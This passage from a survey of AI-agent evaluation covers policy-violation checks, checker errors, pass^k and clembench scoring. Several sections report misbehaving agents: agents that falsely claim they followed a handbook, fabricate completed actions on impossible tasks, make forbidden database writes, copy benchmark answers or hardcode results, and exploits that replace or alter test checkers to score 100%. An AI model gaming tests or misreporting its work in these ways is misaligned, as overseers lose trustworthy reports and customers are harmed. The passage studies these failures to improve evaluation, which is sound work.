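The corrupt share also depends on how many rules an evaluator checks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 episodes in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). But across all of Claude's episodes, 449 of the 723 violations were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol but may do no harm. Rabinovich and colleagues, cited in Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), checked only calls that changed the airline database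 and found hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of them even when the final state was correct.

### Forbidden actions and missing writes

A program can catch some breaches of procedure without a judge if someone has written down in advance which calls a task requires. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Ideal Instruction* for RUT-Bench, a set of tasks in 59 simulated environments where users may be vague, impatient or contradictory. Each task specifies the required calls, the order some of them must follow, and the values the final state must contain. An episode succeeds only if it meets all three requirements. An agent that confirms a room booking without first checking that the room is free fails the order requirement, even if the room was free.

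Tasks can also carry a list of forbidden actions. When an episode fails, an LLM assigns the cause by going through fixed rules and stopping at the first that applies:

1. The agent took a forbidden action.
2. It made no write calls at all.
3. It made some write calls but left out a required one.
4. It wrote before doing the required reads, or used the wrong tool to look something up.
5. It made the right calls in the right order with the wrong values.

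Code computes the inputs to these rules, such as the number of write calls. Because only the first match counts, a forbidden action hides any missing write in the same episode. The forbidden-action rule applies only to failures. The three criteria for success don't mention forbidden actions, so an agent that meets all three but also does something forbidden may still pass.

Acting in the wrong order was the most common cause of failure among the four models that Yang and colleagues analysed this way. Some of these failures may be due to the checker. According to its instructions, the environments class some tools as writes even though their names begin with "get" or "search", so an agent that calls one early can fail for writing too soon.

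*MANTRA* (2026) ran six models on 285 tasks with rule-based checks, and 76% of the failed checks came from a tool call that the agent never made. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which gave agents a long company handbook to follow, found that agents also run a required check and then ignore its result. In nearly every failed episode, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated. Evaluators therefore can't rely on the agent's own report.

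### When the agent lacks a tool or a fact

Agents are especially likely to cut corners when a request is impossible. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated in-car assistant that has 58 tools and 19 policies, such as asking for confirmation before sending an email. In 90 of the 240 tasks, the benchmark removes something the agent needs. If the driver asks for a route to Paris, the route-finding tool may be missing, may no longer accept a destination, or may return "unknown". To succeed, the agent must admit that it can't do what the driver asked, without violating any policies or making faulty tool calls.

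A final state cannot define success on these tasks, so the simulated driver, which is given information about what is missing, labels the agent's answer as an honest admission or a fabrication. A manual review of GPT-5's failures over 450 such episodes found errors by the simulated driver in 22.

Another 50 tasks leave the request ambiguous. The agent has to look for the missing detail, for instance in the driver's saved preferences, and ask only if it can't find it. The agent fails if it acts too early or asks an unnecessary question.

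For these 50 tasks and the 100 ordinary ones, Kirmayr and colleagues also check the state of the car after every turn. An agent that opens the wrong window and closes it again fails this check because the movement could have distracted the driver. τ-bench's comparison would miss such a breach because the final state is correct.

Models that did well on possible tasks weren't necessarily honest about impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 84% of its attempts at ordinary tasks and 59% at tasks with something missing, compared with 76% and 74% for GPT-5 and 64% and 39% for the older GPT-4.1. None of these models is current. In the failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed, GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done things it couldn't do. GPT-5 more often failed to mention a step it couldn't carry out, such as the weather check that the policy requires before opening the sunroof. Even when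 the weather tool was available, GPT-5 made this check in only some attempts, so it evidently could follow the rule but didn't do so reliably.

### Rule-based checks and LLM judges

Kirmayr and colleagues check 12 of their 19 policies with code and use an LLM judge for the other seven, which code can't verify. The two methods can give very different results on the same episodes.

Im compared a rule-based check with LLM judges on 2,160 τ²-bench episodes. The check tests only whether the task called for a write and whether the agent made one. Two human annotators labelled 120 of the episodes and found 11 in which the agent had made a write that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. The rule-based check caught all 11. An LLM judge that read the transcript passed at least ten of the 11, with or without the policy document. These conversations could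 be polite and smooth throughout. A stronger judge without the policy passed six. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly.

The rule had a large advantage because it used the benchmark's information on whether each task called for a write. A company whose agent serves real customers doesn't have that information in advance. The rule also can't detect a bad write in a task that calls for a write, so it would classify Mistral's $209 upgrade as correct.

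Im's results show how much a judge's verdicts can change with the model and the information it receives, though they don't transfer directly to PAE, whose judge is also given the task's correct answer. Similarly, RUT-Bench's LLM judge gave the leading models high marks for tool discipline, but most of their episodes failed the rule-based criteria, mainly because of the order of tool calls. The judge's instructions mention blind and repetitive tool use but not order.

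LLM judges approve some invalid calls and block some valid ones. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that approves or blocks an agent's calls before they run. The verifier approved one call because the agent claimed that a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the environment then rejected the payment for lack of funds. It also blocked a valid booking change because the agent hadn't formally offered insurance again, although the customer had already declined it. Code would have prevented the first error by checking the card's balance. Preventing the second requires considering what the rule is for, which is harder to program.

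### When the policy is ambiguous

Both methods assume that the policy has one correct reading. If it doesn't, an evaluator may record a violation where the agent made a reasonable choice. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), a later paper by PAE's first author, takes up this objection and distinguishes two problems. In a *loophole*, the policy doesn't cover the case, is ambiguous or contradicts itself, and the expected answer is one of several that an agent could defend. This calls for a clearer policy or more than one accepted answer. In an *annotation conflict*, the expected answer contradicts the policy under any reading, so the answer key needs to be replaced.

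Cao went through the τ²-bench policies clause by clause and found 17 loopholes, which affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. For example, the airline forbids changing a basic economy flight but lets any customer upgrade the cabin, and customers in higher cabins may change flights. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight, so some agents allow it and others refuse.

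Success averaged 37% on the seven ambiguous tasks and 51% on the rest, and the gap was widest for GPT-5, at 32 percentage points. Cao attributes the gap to ambiguity, arguing that harder tasks should have hurt the strongest model least. That is plausible, but seven tasks is a small sample, and a task could be included only if at least one attempt at it had failed, which itself lowers the average.

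The retail policy has gaps too, but they affected none of the 114 retail tasks because the retail tools close them. For instance, once an agent has modified an order, the tools reject any further change, so the policy's vagueness about second attempts doesn't matter. This may also help explain Im's finding that, without extra safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones.

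Ambiguity in the policy makes some of PAE's findings less certain than others. Whether a flight leaves at 5 p.m. or 11 p.m. doesn't depend on how anyone reads the policy. In the counts from the 131 episodes, violations that do depend on the policy make up 78% of Kimi's total, 65% of GPT-5's and 51% of Mistral's, so Kimi's corrupt share is the most open to dispute. Three of the eight episodes that Cao and colleagues describe in detail come from the seven affected tasks (the false Gold member and the two involving the family emergency). Even in those episodes, the most serious errors, such as the invented flight, would be wrong on any reading of the policy.

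Annotation conflicts can do more damage, because they reward agents for breaking the policy. Princeton HAL warns on its *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks that 24 of the 50 have known faults. It now offers a cleaned set of 26. One reason it gives for excluding tasks is that the answer key requires the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that obeys the policy fails.

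Fixing individual tasks doesn't remove the ambiguity in the policy. The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised 29 airline tasks, including all seven on Cao's list, but it changed only the customers' scripts and the expected actions, not the policy text. The benchmark now permits upgrading and then changing the flight in one task but not in another. Cao recommends that developers audit the policy before writing answer keys, accept several outcomes where the text allows them, and report scores with and without the affected tasks.

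The problem is likely to be worse outside benchmarks. *DRIP-R* (2026), which tests agents on a real retailer's policy documents, notes that most benchmarks use short policies written in clear, unambiguous language. By a standard readability formula, the retailer's documents take about 12 years of schooling to understand, compared with eight to ten for the policies in earlier benchmarks.

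## Scoring final success

A checker decides whether an agent reached its goal by comparing the end of the episode with what the task required. The checker can be a program, an LLM or a person. τ-bench's checker compares databases, while others compare answers, run tests or ask an LLM for a verdict. All of them make mistakes, and some published success rates have been wrong by tens of percentage points.

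### Answers, final states and tests

The simplest checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. In Find the Impostors, for example, it can compare "My Answer: 1,2,3,4" directly with the secret. Ordinary language is harder to check because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "$45" and "45 dollars". A program that requires the whole reply to match fails correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. A program that looks for the correct answer anywhere in the reply passes an agent that lists every possibility or writes "not 45". Zhu, Jin and colleagues warn about all of these faults in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, part of *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025).

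If the task is to change something, the checker can compare the agent's final state with the correct one, as τ-bench does. It can compute the correct state by replaying a reference list of actions from the same starting point, and the agent may reach that state through different actions. The checker should also examine parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to touch, or it will miss an agent that does the job but also deletes an unrelated file.

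For programming tasks, the checker runs the agent's code on chosen inputs and examines the results. Any program that behaves correctly passes, however it is written, but a program that passes may still fail on untested inputs.

### Partial credit

Success rates don't distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that never started. AgentBoard therefore also reports a *progress rate*, the proportion of sub-goals completed. Suppose an evaluator splits the orange-juice task into four sub-goals: find the thermometer, find the juice, heat it, and read the temperature as it melts. An agent that completes only the first three has a progress rate of 75% and a success rate of zero.

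The progress rate can also show when an agent gets stuck. Most of the open-weight models that AgentBoard tested in 2024 stopped making progress after about six steps. GPT-4 and two other proprietary models were still making progress after 30 steps in the household and planning tasks, though they levelled off early in the web and tool tasks.

Someone has to write the sub-goals, and counting them gives each equal weight. Partial progress may also be worse than none. An agent that cancels a customer's old flight but never books the new one has completed half of its sub-goals but left the customer without a flight.

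### When an LLM infers the final state

A checker that compares databases needs a database, and a realistic one takes a lot of work to build. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this work by having LLMs simulate the database.

Each of their 208 scenarios, which cover shopping and payment accounts, specifies the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the starting state of the account, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. One LLM simulates the user and others simulate the tools. After each tool call, another LLM, the *state tracker*, uses the episode so far to infer what the database would now contain and records this as the *proxy state*. If the balance is $450 and a tool reports that it has added $100, the proxy balance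 becomes $550, but if the tool reports an error, it stays at $450. The simulated tools use the proxy state to answer later calls.

The tracker builds its record from the whole history each time instead of updating the previous one, so that an early mistake is less likely to carry forward. When the episode ends, an LLM judge compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent completed the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault. A second judge looks for information that the simulated user or tools made up.

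Chuang and colleagues report over 90% agreement between humans and their LLM judges, but agreement was lower on goal completion, which determines the score. Two experts labelled 50 conversations. The paper reports that both experts and the judge agreed 82.7% of the time on goal completion and 94.7% of the time on each of the two kinds of made-up information. The headline figure may be the average of these three rates, which is 90.7%.

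Even 82.7% may be too high, because it may be the share of pairs of labels that agreed, not the share of conversations on which all three labellers agreed. No whole number of conversations out of 50 gives 82.7%, but 124 out of 150 does, and three labellers make 150 pairwise comparisons over 50 conversations. If the figure does count pairs, and each label was a yes or a no, then all three labellers agreed on only 37 conversations (74%). The experts may have disagreed with each other on some of the other 13, so the judge wasn't necessarily wrong on all of them.

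Three people also checked the tracker's record after 50 tool calls and, by majority vote, judged it correct 92% of the time. Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered all five agents' scores by 5 to 12 percentage points (GPT-5's fell from 86% to 76%) but didn't change their order. The method therefore seems better for comparing agents under one judge than for estimating how often an agent would succeed with real customers.

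*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains that a judge that accepts too readily inflates the scores of poor systems, while one that rejects too readily withholds credit from good ones. In *TeamBench* (2026), where LLMs checked the work of other agents on their team, the checkers accepted 49.4% of the work that a program failed and rejected only 6.6% of the work that it passed. People make such mistakes too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 web-browsing episodes that had counted as successes and judged eight of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to find a picture of a desktop screenshot and chose a mobile one.

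### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

LLM outputs are partly random, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators summarise repeated attempts in two ways. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent has made *n* attempts at a task and succeeded in *c* of them, the estimates are

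pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items, which is zero if b is larger than a. The first formula subtracts the share of selections that contain only failures, and the second gives the share that contain only successes.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, the 8 runs form 28 possible pairs. One pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28. Fifteen pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28.

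| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 53.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 35.7% |
| 4 | 100% | 21.4% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

Raising the success rate to the power of *k* overstates the agent's consistency because it includes selections that use the same successful run more than once. Here it gives 0.75⁴, or 31.6%, instead of 21.4%.

A benchmark averages these estimates over its tasks, and the averages show whether an agent's failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in some of them. Suppose one agent solves every task in 6 of 8 runs, and another solves three quarters of the tasks every time and the rest never. Both have a success rate of 75%. The first agent has a pass@4 of 100% and a pass^4 of 21%, while the second scores 75% on both. The first would be more useful to a programmer who can test four attempts and keep one that works. An airline would probably prefer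 the second, since its customers don't get four attempts and its staff could learn which requests to handle themselves.

Checker errors distort pass^k more than they distort an ordinary success rate. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of correct episodes at random, a perfect agent has a success rate of 95% but a pass^5 of only 77%. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had caused pass^5 to understate the performance of leading agents by nearly 50%.

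### What MTR-Bench's accuracy figures measure

In MTR-Bench, *accuracy* is the number of successful episodes divided by the number of episodes. These are the results for five of the models, averaged over the four classes of task:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 56.1% | 41.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.6% | 37.3% | 29.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 49.6% | 33.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 47.5% | 36.2% | 29.1% |
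| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 16.9% | 12.1% |

These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average at every level, but R1 was ahead of it by 9 to 13 points in State Operation, the class that includes the maze.

Li and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy under limits of 5, 10 and 15 turns, so the figures are not success rates under the 15-turn limit, and solving instances in fewer turns can raise a model's score. An agent that solves 60% of its instances, always between turns 6 and 10, would score 0%, 60% and 60% under the three limits and average 40%. An agent that solves 50%, always within five turns, would average 50% and rank higher. Li and colleagues report that o3-mini had no clear advantage at five turns and gained the most from extra turns, so the averages probably understate its lead at 15.

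The averaging also means that even an agent with perfect logic couldn't score 100% on some tasks. In Find the Impostors, an agent with *t* turns can receive at most *t* − 1 yes-or-no replies before its last chance to answer, and can therefore distinguish at most 2^(t−1) secrets. With five turns that is 16, fewer than the 50, 420 or 3,498 possible secrets at the three levels. The highest average accuracy that any strategy could expect is therefore:

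| Players | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (easy) | 32% | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| 9 (medium) | 4% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 12 (hard) | 0.5% | 15% | 100% | 38% |

The best possible score on this task at the hard level is 38%, and the turn limits cause part of the drop from easy to hard. The prompt doesn't mention a limit, so the agent has no reason to hurry or to risk a guess on its last turn.

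In the games, scores also depend on an opponent that moves at random. Li and colleagues chose it because models struggled even against random play, but it often fails to exploit the agent's mistakes. A knight has between two and eight moves, so if the agent leaves its knight under attack in Knight Battle, the chance that the opponent captures it is between one in eight and one in two. o3-mini won 85% of the easy games, its best result in any class, but this is weak evidence of how it would do against a competent player.

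The random opponent also means that the same moves can win one game and lose another. Li and colleagues nevertheless treat a single run as reliable because, they say, the environment is deterministic. To check, they repeated four tasks with R1 and reported standard deviations of 0.24 to 1.04 percentage points. They label these figures "pass@16", although they measure variation between runs, not the chance of at least one success in 16 runs. The deviations are surprisingly small. Each level of a task has 30 instances, so one more success would change a run's accuracy by at least 1.1 points, even after averaging over the three limits. A deviation of 0.24 would mean that almost every run had the same number of successes, even though R1's outputs were sampled at random.

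### Efficiency

MTR-Bench measures *efficiency* by comparing two models on the problems that both solved:

Eff(A, B) = problems that A solved in fewer turns than B / problems that both solved

Models A and B might both solve the same three problems, A in 4, 5 and 14 turns and B in 5, 6 and 4. Eff(A, B) would then be 2/3 because A was faster on two of the problems, even though A used 23 turns in total and B used 15. The measure doesn't account for the size of the difference, and a tie counts for neither model.

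Li and colleagues compared o3-mini, R1 and QwQ-32B on 100 problems per class that all three had solved. On these problems, R1 was the most efficient and o3-mini the least. But the average number of turns on solved problems was 9.0 for o3-mini, 6.9 for R1 and 5.9 for QwQ-32B, which puts QwQ-32B ahead of R1. If each average covers all the problems the model solved, a model that solves harder problems will tend to look slower. Comparing models on shared problems avoids this.

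Both measures leave out failures, which favours agents that guess. In the six-player episode, the agent guessed with a 1 in 16 chance of being right and succeeded on turn four. It would count as more efficient than an agent that kept asking until it was certain, and the many episodes where such a guess failed wouldn't count against it. o3-mini's extra turns may have been wasted, or they may be why it solved more problems.

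The number of turns is also only one measure of efficiency. R1 averaged more turns than QwQ-32B but used less text on most problems in three of the four classes. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) records steps, tokens and time for every run. On AgentBench's web-shopping tasks, two old models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B, scored within two points of each other, but Llama-2-70B took five times as many steps and read 15 times as many tokens.

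### Credit for doing nothing

A checker can be wrong because it misjudges the result (a failure of *outcome validity*) or because the task can be passed without the skill it is meant to test (a failure of *task validity*). Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven. They measured the effect of several faults, including some in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark that they examined separately:

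| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An agent that does nothing passes impossible tasks | Up to +38 |
| CVE-Bench | The checker looks for a certain command in a log, whether or not it ran | +32.5 |
| KernelBench | Random tests of GPU code never vary the shape of the data | +31 |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an LLM judge that nobody had validated | +1.4 to +5.2 |
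| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | −28 |

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the correct final database is the unchanged one. An agent that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks, and so beats an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this fault. The 38% is what a trivial agent could score, not the amount by which a real agent's score is inflated, because a real agent may have refused for the right reason. The score alone can't show whether it did. Publishing a do-nothing agent's score next to the others would at least show readers what score is possible without any skill.

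WebArena's judge had a similar weakness: it accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". Guessing can also raise an agent's score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used an LLM to search the logs from three of the benchmarks for unusual behaviour. On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, some agents scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by searching. The instruction not to guess lowered the accuracy of more cautious models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes found the right information but declined to answer.

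### Correct work that fails

Some checkers reject valid solutions or accept wrong ones. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real software bugs and runs tests on the result. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the tasks that passed this screening. A year later, researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. Zhang and colleagues also ran their own tests of official checkers and report defects in those of six benchmarks.

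Expert review continues to find false failures. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, the task writers read the failed attempts and found that nine of 168 attempts had been wrongly marked as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise examines 150 episodes that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Such reviews can't find wrong answers that passed, so they can only raise scores.

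A checker can also fail to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested the same nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two *scaffolds*, the software that connects a model to its tools. One was specific to the benchmark, and the other, called Generalist, was general-purpose. Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks that involve the database, which suggested that general-purpose agents are much less accurate.

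*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to how episodes ended. τ-bench grades an episode only when the agent calls a tool that ends it or the simulated customer writes the stop marker. Generalist usually sent one last message and quit. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the marker, so the checker never compared the databases and the leaderboard recorded a failure. Only 51% of Generalist's episodes were graded, compared with 98% for the other scaffold. When Liu graded the rest under the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

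Most of that gain came from tasks where the database should stay unchanged, so the corrected score gives Generalist the same easy credit that the other scaffold already received. On tasks that require a change, Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. In each of the 23 previously ungraded episodes that passed on those tasks once graded, the agent had made the required change but received no credit.

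Updating a checker can cause new errors. τ²-bench lets users regrade old episodes with new code, which rebuilds the environment based partly on the agent's name. When four files recorded under a slightly different name were regraded, the customer's tools were missing, and scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual calls but still produced a score. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the Generalist fault within five weeks and now describe the affected scores as a lower bound, but they have not changed the archived results.

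An agent's score can change with its scaffold even when the success criteria stay the same. *UniACE* runs every model in one common scaffold and keeps each benchmark's own success criteria. In that scaffold, GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's retail tasks fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. A success rate therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, and comparing scores across leaderboards that use different scaffolds can rank models in the wrong order.

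### Exploited tests

Agents can also pass by tampering with the checker. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive on the agent's own machine. The password prevented reading the files but not replacing them, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues showed that an agent could swap in a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. Zhang and colleagues describe another exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a task. It worked because the official checkers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted the output as valid.

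Researchers built these exploits to show what was possible, so a score of 100% doesn't measure how often ordinary agents cheat. Logs of ordinary runs contain milder cases. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases where an agent on AssistantBench located the benchmark's answers online, and several where agents on two scientific benchmarks wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Kirgis and colleagues list others from published reports, including coding agents that found the fix in a project's version history.

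Running the tests in an environment that the agent has never touched would prevent it from replacing them. An agent could still pass by looking up the answer, because a correct fix passes any fair test even if it was copied. Evaluators can block access to the answers or search the logs for signs of copying, which is how Kapoor and colleagues found their cases.

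## Separating rule-following from skill in the scores

A success rate combines how often an agent broke the rules with how well it did when it kept to them. If breaking the rules ends an episode and counts as a failure, simple arithmetic separates the two:

overall success rate = played rate × success rate among played episodes

In Knight Battle, the first invalid move loses the game. Suppose an agent starts 30 games, loses six through invalid moves, and wins 18 of the other 24. Its played rate is 80%, and its success rate among played games is 75%. Multiplying these rates gives its overall success rate of 60%, or 18 games out of 30. MTR-Bench's invalid rate can't be used to replace the played rate in this calculation because it counts invalid turns, not aborted episodes.

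One model can follow instructions more reliably than another but play worse. In the 2025 chess study by Kolasani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Max never forfeited a game through an instruction error, but it drew 29 of its 30 games against the random opponent and lost the other. DeepSeek-R1 forfeited 18 games, but won seven of the 12 it finished and drew the other five. Counting a draw as half a win gives Qwen2.5-Max 48% and R1 32%, although R1 was evidently the better player.

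### clembench and the clemscore

*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of games played in text, separates rule-following from skill in its scores. A program called the Game Master monitors play and aborts the episode if a player's moves are still invalid after a set number of reminders.

Each game also has a *quality* score from 0 to 100, which covers only the played episodes. In Taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other has three guesses. Quality is 100 divided by the number of guesses needed, or zero if all three are wrong. In a drawing game, one player describes a grid of characters and the other reproduces it, and quality measures how closely the two grids match. GPT-3.5 played 97.5% of the drawing episodes with a quality of 60, while GPT-4 played 77.5% with a quality of 89. GPT-4 sometimes broke the rules by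 sending the instructions for several turns in one message.

The *clemscore* combines the two measures over all games:

clemscore = average played rate × average quality / 100

The clembench project page, *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, presents the clemscore as an indicator of both instruction following and goal-directed conversation. The score alone can't show which of the two a model lacks. For example, *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (Huq and Madhyastha, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters, played 28.57% of its episodes with a quality score of 41.70, which gave it a clemscore of 11.91. A model that played only 12% of its episodes, but played those perfectly, would have almost the same clemscore.

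### When the hard episodes drop out

Quality is averaged only over the episodes that an agent managed to play, and these may be the easy ones. Suppose two equally skilled agents, A and B, each solve 90% of the easy episodes they play and 30% of the hard ones. Both attempt 50 of each kind, but the monitor aborts 40 of agent B's hard episodes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy episodes solved | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
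| Hard episodes solved | 15 of 50 | 3 of 10 |
| Played rate | 100% | 60% |
| Quality | 60 | 80 |
| Overall success rate | 60% | 48% |

Agent B's quality is 20 points higher only because it played fewer hard episodes. The overall success rates are still correct because they count every aborted episode as a failure. If a developer fixed the rule violations and changed nothing else, B's quality would fall from 80 to 60 and its success rate would rise from 48% to 60%.

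An evaluator who knows which episodes are hard can report them separately from the rest. Otherwise, the evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest success rates B could have had without aborts. The rate would be 48% if B had lost all 40 aborted episodes and 88% if it had won them all. The true rate, 60%, falls within this range, but the evaluator can't narrow the range using B's results alone.

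In an extreme case from the 2023 clembench results, Falcon-40B completed only two of the benchmark's 250 episodes, with quality scores of 50 and 100. Its average quality was therefore 75, while GPT-4, which completed nearly all of the episodes, averaged about 62. The clemscores were 0.71 for Falcon-40B and 59.48 for GPT-4.

*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people played 10 to 15 episodes of each of four games. They never broke the rules and completed every episode, with an average quality of 86.93. Their lowest score was 72 in Wordle, where the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each one which letters are right. Their highest was 100 in a game of picking out a described picture. The best model on the leaderboard at the time, o3-mini, averaged 82.23 on the same games. That comparison covers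 only quality, so aborted episodes could have made the model look closer to human level than it was.

### Averages over several games

The clemscore averages the played rates and the qualities separately before multiplying them, which can give a very different result from multiplying within each game first. Suppose that a model plays every episode of one game with a quality of 20, and 20% of the episodes of another with a quality of 100. The average played rate is 60% and the average quality is 60, so the clemscore is 36. Multiplying within each game first gives 20 for both games and so an average of 20, which is also the average quality when every aborted episode counts as zero.

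The per-game results in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) show how much this matters in practice. Li trained the same small Qwen model and tested it on 21 hidden sets of games and other tasks. The trained model played 3.3% of the episodes, apparently one out of 30, in a version of Wordle where a second player comments on each guess, and 10% in a version with a written clue. Its quality score was 100 in both. These two games contribute 7.9 points to the model's clemscore of 41.2, but would contribute 0.6 if played rate and quality were multiplied within each game before averaging.

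Over all 21 sets, training raised the clemscore from 13.4 to 41.2, a gain of about 28 points. The average product rose from 16.4 to 38.8, a gain of about 22 points. That is still large, but anyone comparing two models a few points apart should check both calculations.

### Training a model to play, then to play well

Both studies trained the small Qwen model in stages, first to stay in the game and then to make better moves. Huq and Madhyastha began with 20,202 complete transcripts of successful episodes. For the second stage, they cut the transcripts into about 106,000 single decisions, each containing the history so far and the action that followed. For the final version, they went back to the first-stage model and trained it on 30,000 of those decisions, plus 1,000 that a larger model had graded and 100 exercises in correcting an invalid action.

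| Model | Played (%) | Quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.57 | 41.70 | 11.91 |
| First stage: whole episodes | 85.60 | 53.46 | 45.76 |
| Second stage: single decisions | 83.77 | 63.65 | 53.32 |
| Final version | 83.30 | 68.57 | 57.12 |

The first stage raised the played rate by 57 points and quality by about 12. The untrained and first-stage models played very different sets of episodes, so the change in quality may partly reflect that difference. The later quality gains of 10 and 5 points are better evidence of skill, because the played rate hardly changed.

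The correction exercises dealt with format errors, such as a missing prefix or an explanation added to the answer, but the played rate fell slightly in the final version while quality rose. Only 100 of the 31,100 examples were correction exercises, so these changes are weak evidence of the exercises' effect. All the results come from single training runs. In the official tests on hidden episodes, the final model gained 32.85 clemscore points in familiar games and 6.53 in unfamiliar ones. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to the games it had trained on.

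Li also started by training on whole successful episodes, which raised the played rate from 31% to 84% and quality from 42 to 52. The next stages focused on Wordle, using training data that paired a valid guess with a faulty one for the same history, such as a repeat of the previous guess or a word with a letter cut off. After three rounds of this training, the model played all three Wordle test episodes without breaking a rule, but its quality was still zero because it had not learned to find the word.

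Li then scaled down the changes that training had made to the model, to preserve its general abilities. This brought back guesses of the wrong length, and the program aborted all three Wordle episodes, but the clemscore for all 14 games still rose.

Only the large gain from the first training stage in this study is well established, and the smaller gains are hard to tell from noise. Software faults caused two planned training stages to leave the model unchanged, so Li accidentally evaluated the same model three times. Its clemscore ranged from 43.35 to 44.09. In a separate set of runs, two of the three Wordle rounds changed the score in the opposite direction.

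In unfamiliar games, Li's final model had a lower played rate than the untrained one (33% against 35%) but a higher quality (24 against 11). The average product of the two measures also rose, from 3.8 to 8.3, so the model improved overall, and the higher quality was not merely the result of hard episodes dropping out. Most of the improvement came from three variants of Wordle. In another game, Chronicle, the played rate fell from 100% to 3%.

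### Supplying one ability from outside

Evaluators can also separate abilities by experiment, supplying one from outside and measuring how much the success rate rises. For compliance, they can give the model a list of legal moves, as in the Chinese chess test described earlier. Since the models in that test also received an updated board, the comparison doesn't show which of the two they needed.

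Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, ran such experiments on parts of the agent's skill. They built three small tasks in which a program can always compute the best action:

- In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list until it matches a target. It must work from left to right, and each deletion changes the positions of the items after it.
- In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching structure for a certain value, opening one node at a time.
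- In GridWorld, the agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes.

An *oracle*, a program with access to the right answer, could help the agent in three ways. It could describe the next small step of an optimal plan, state the current situation (such as the current contents of the list), or replace the earlier conversation with that statement. The third kind of help requires the second, so there are six possible combinations, including no help.

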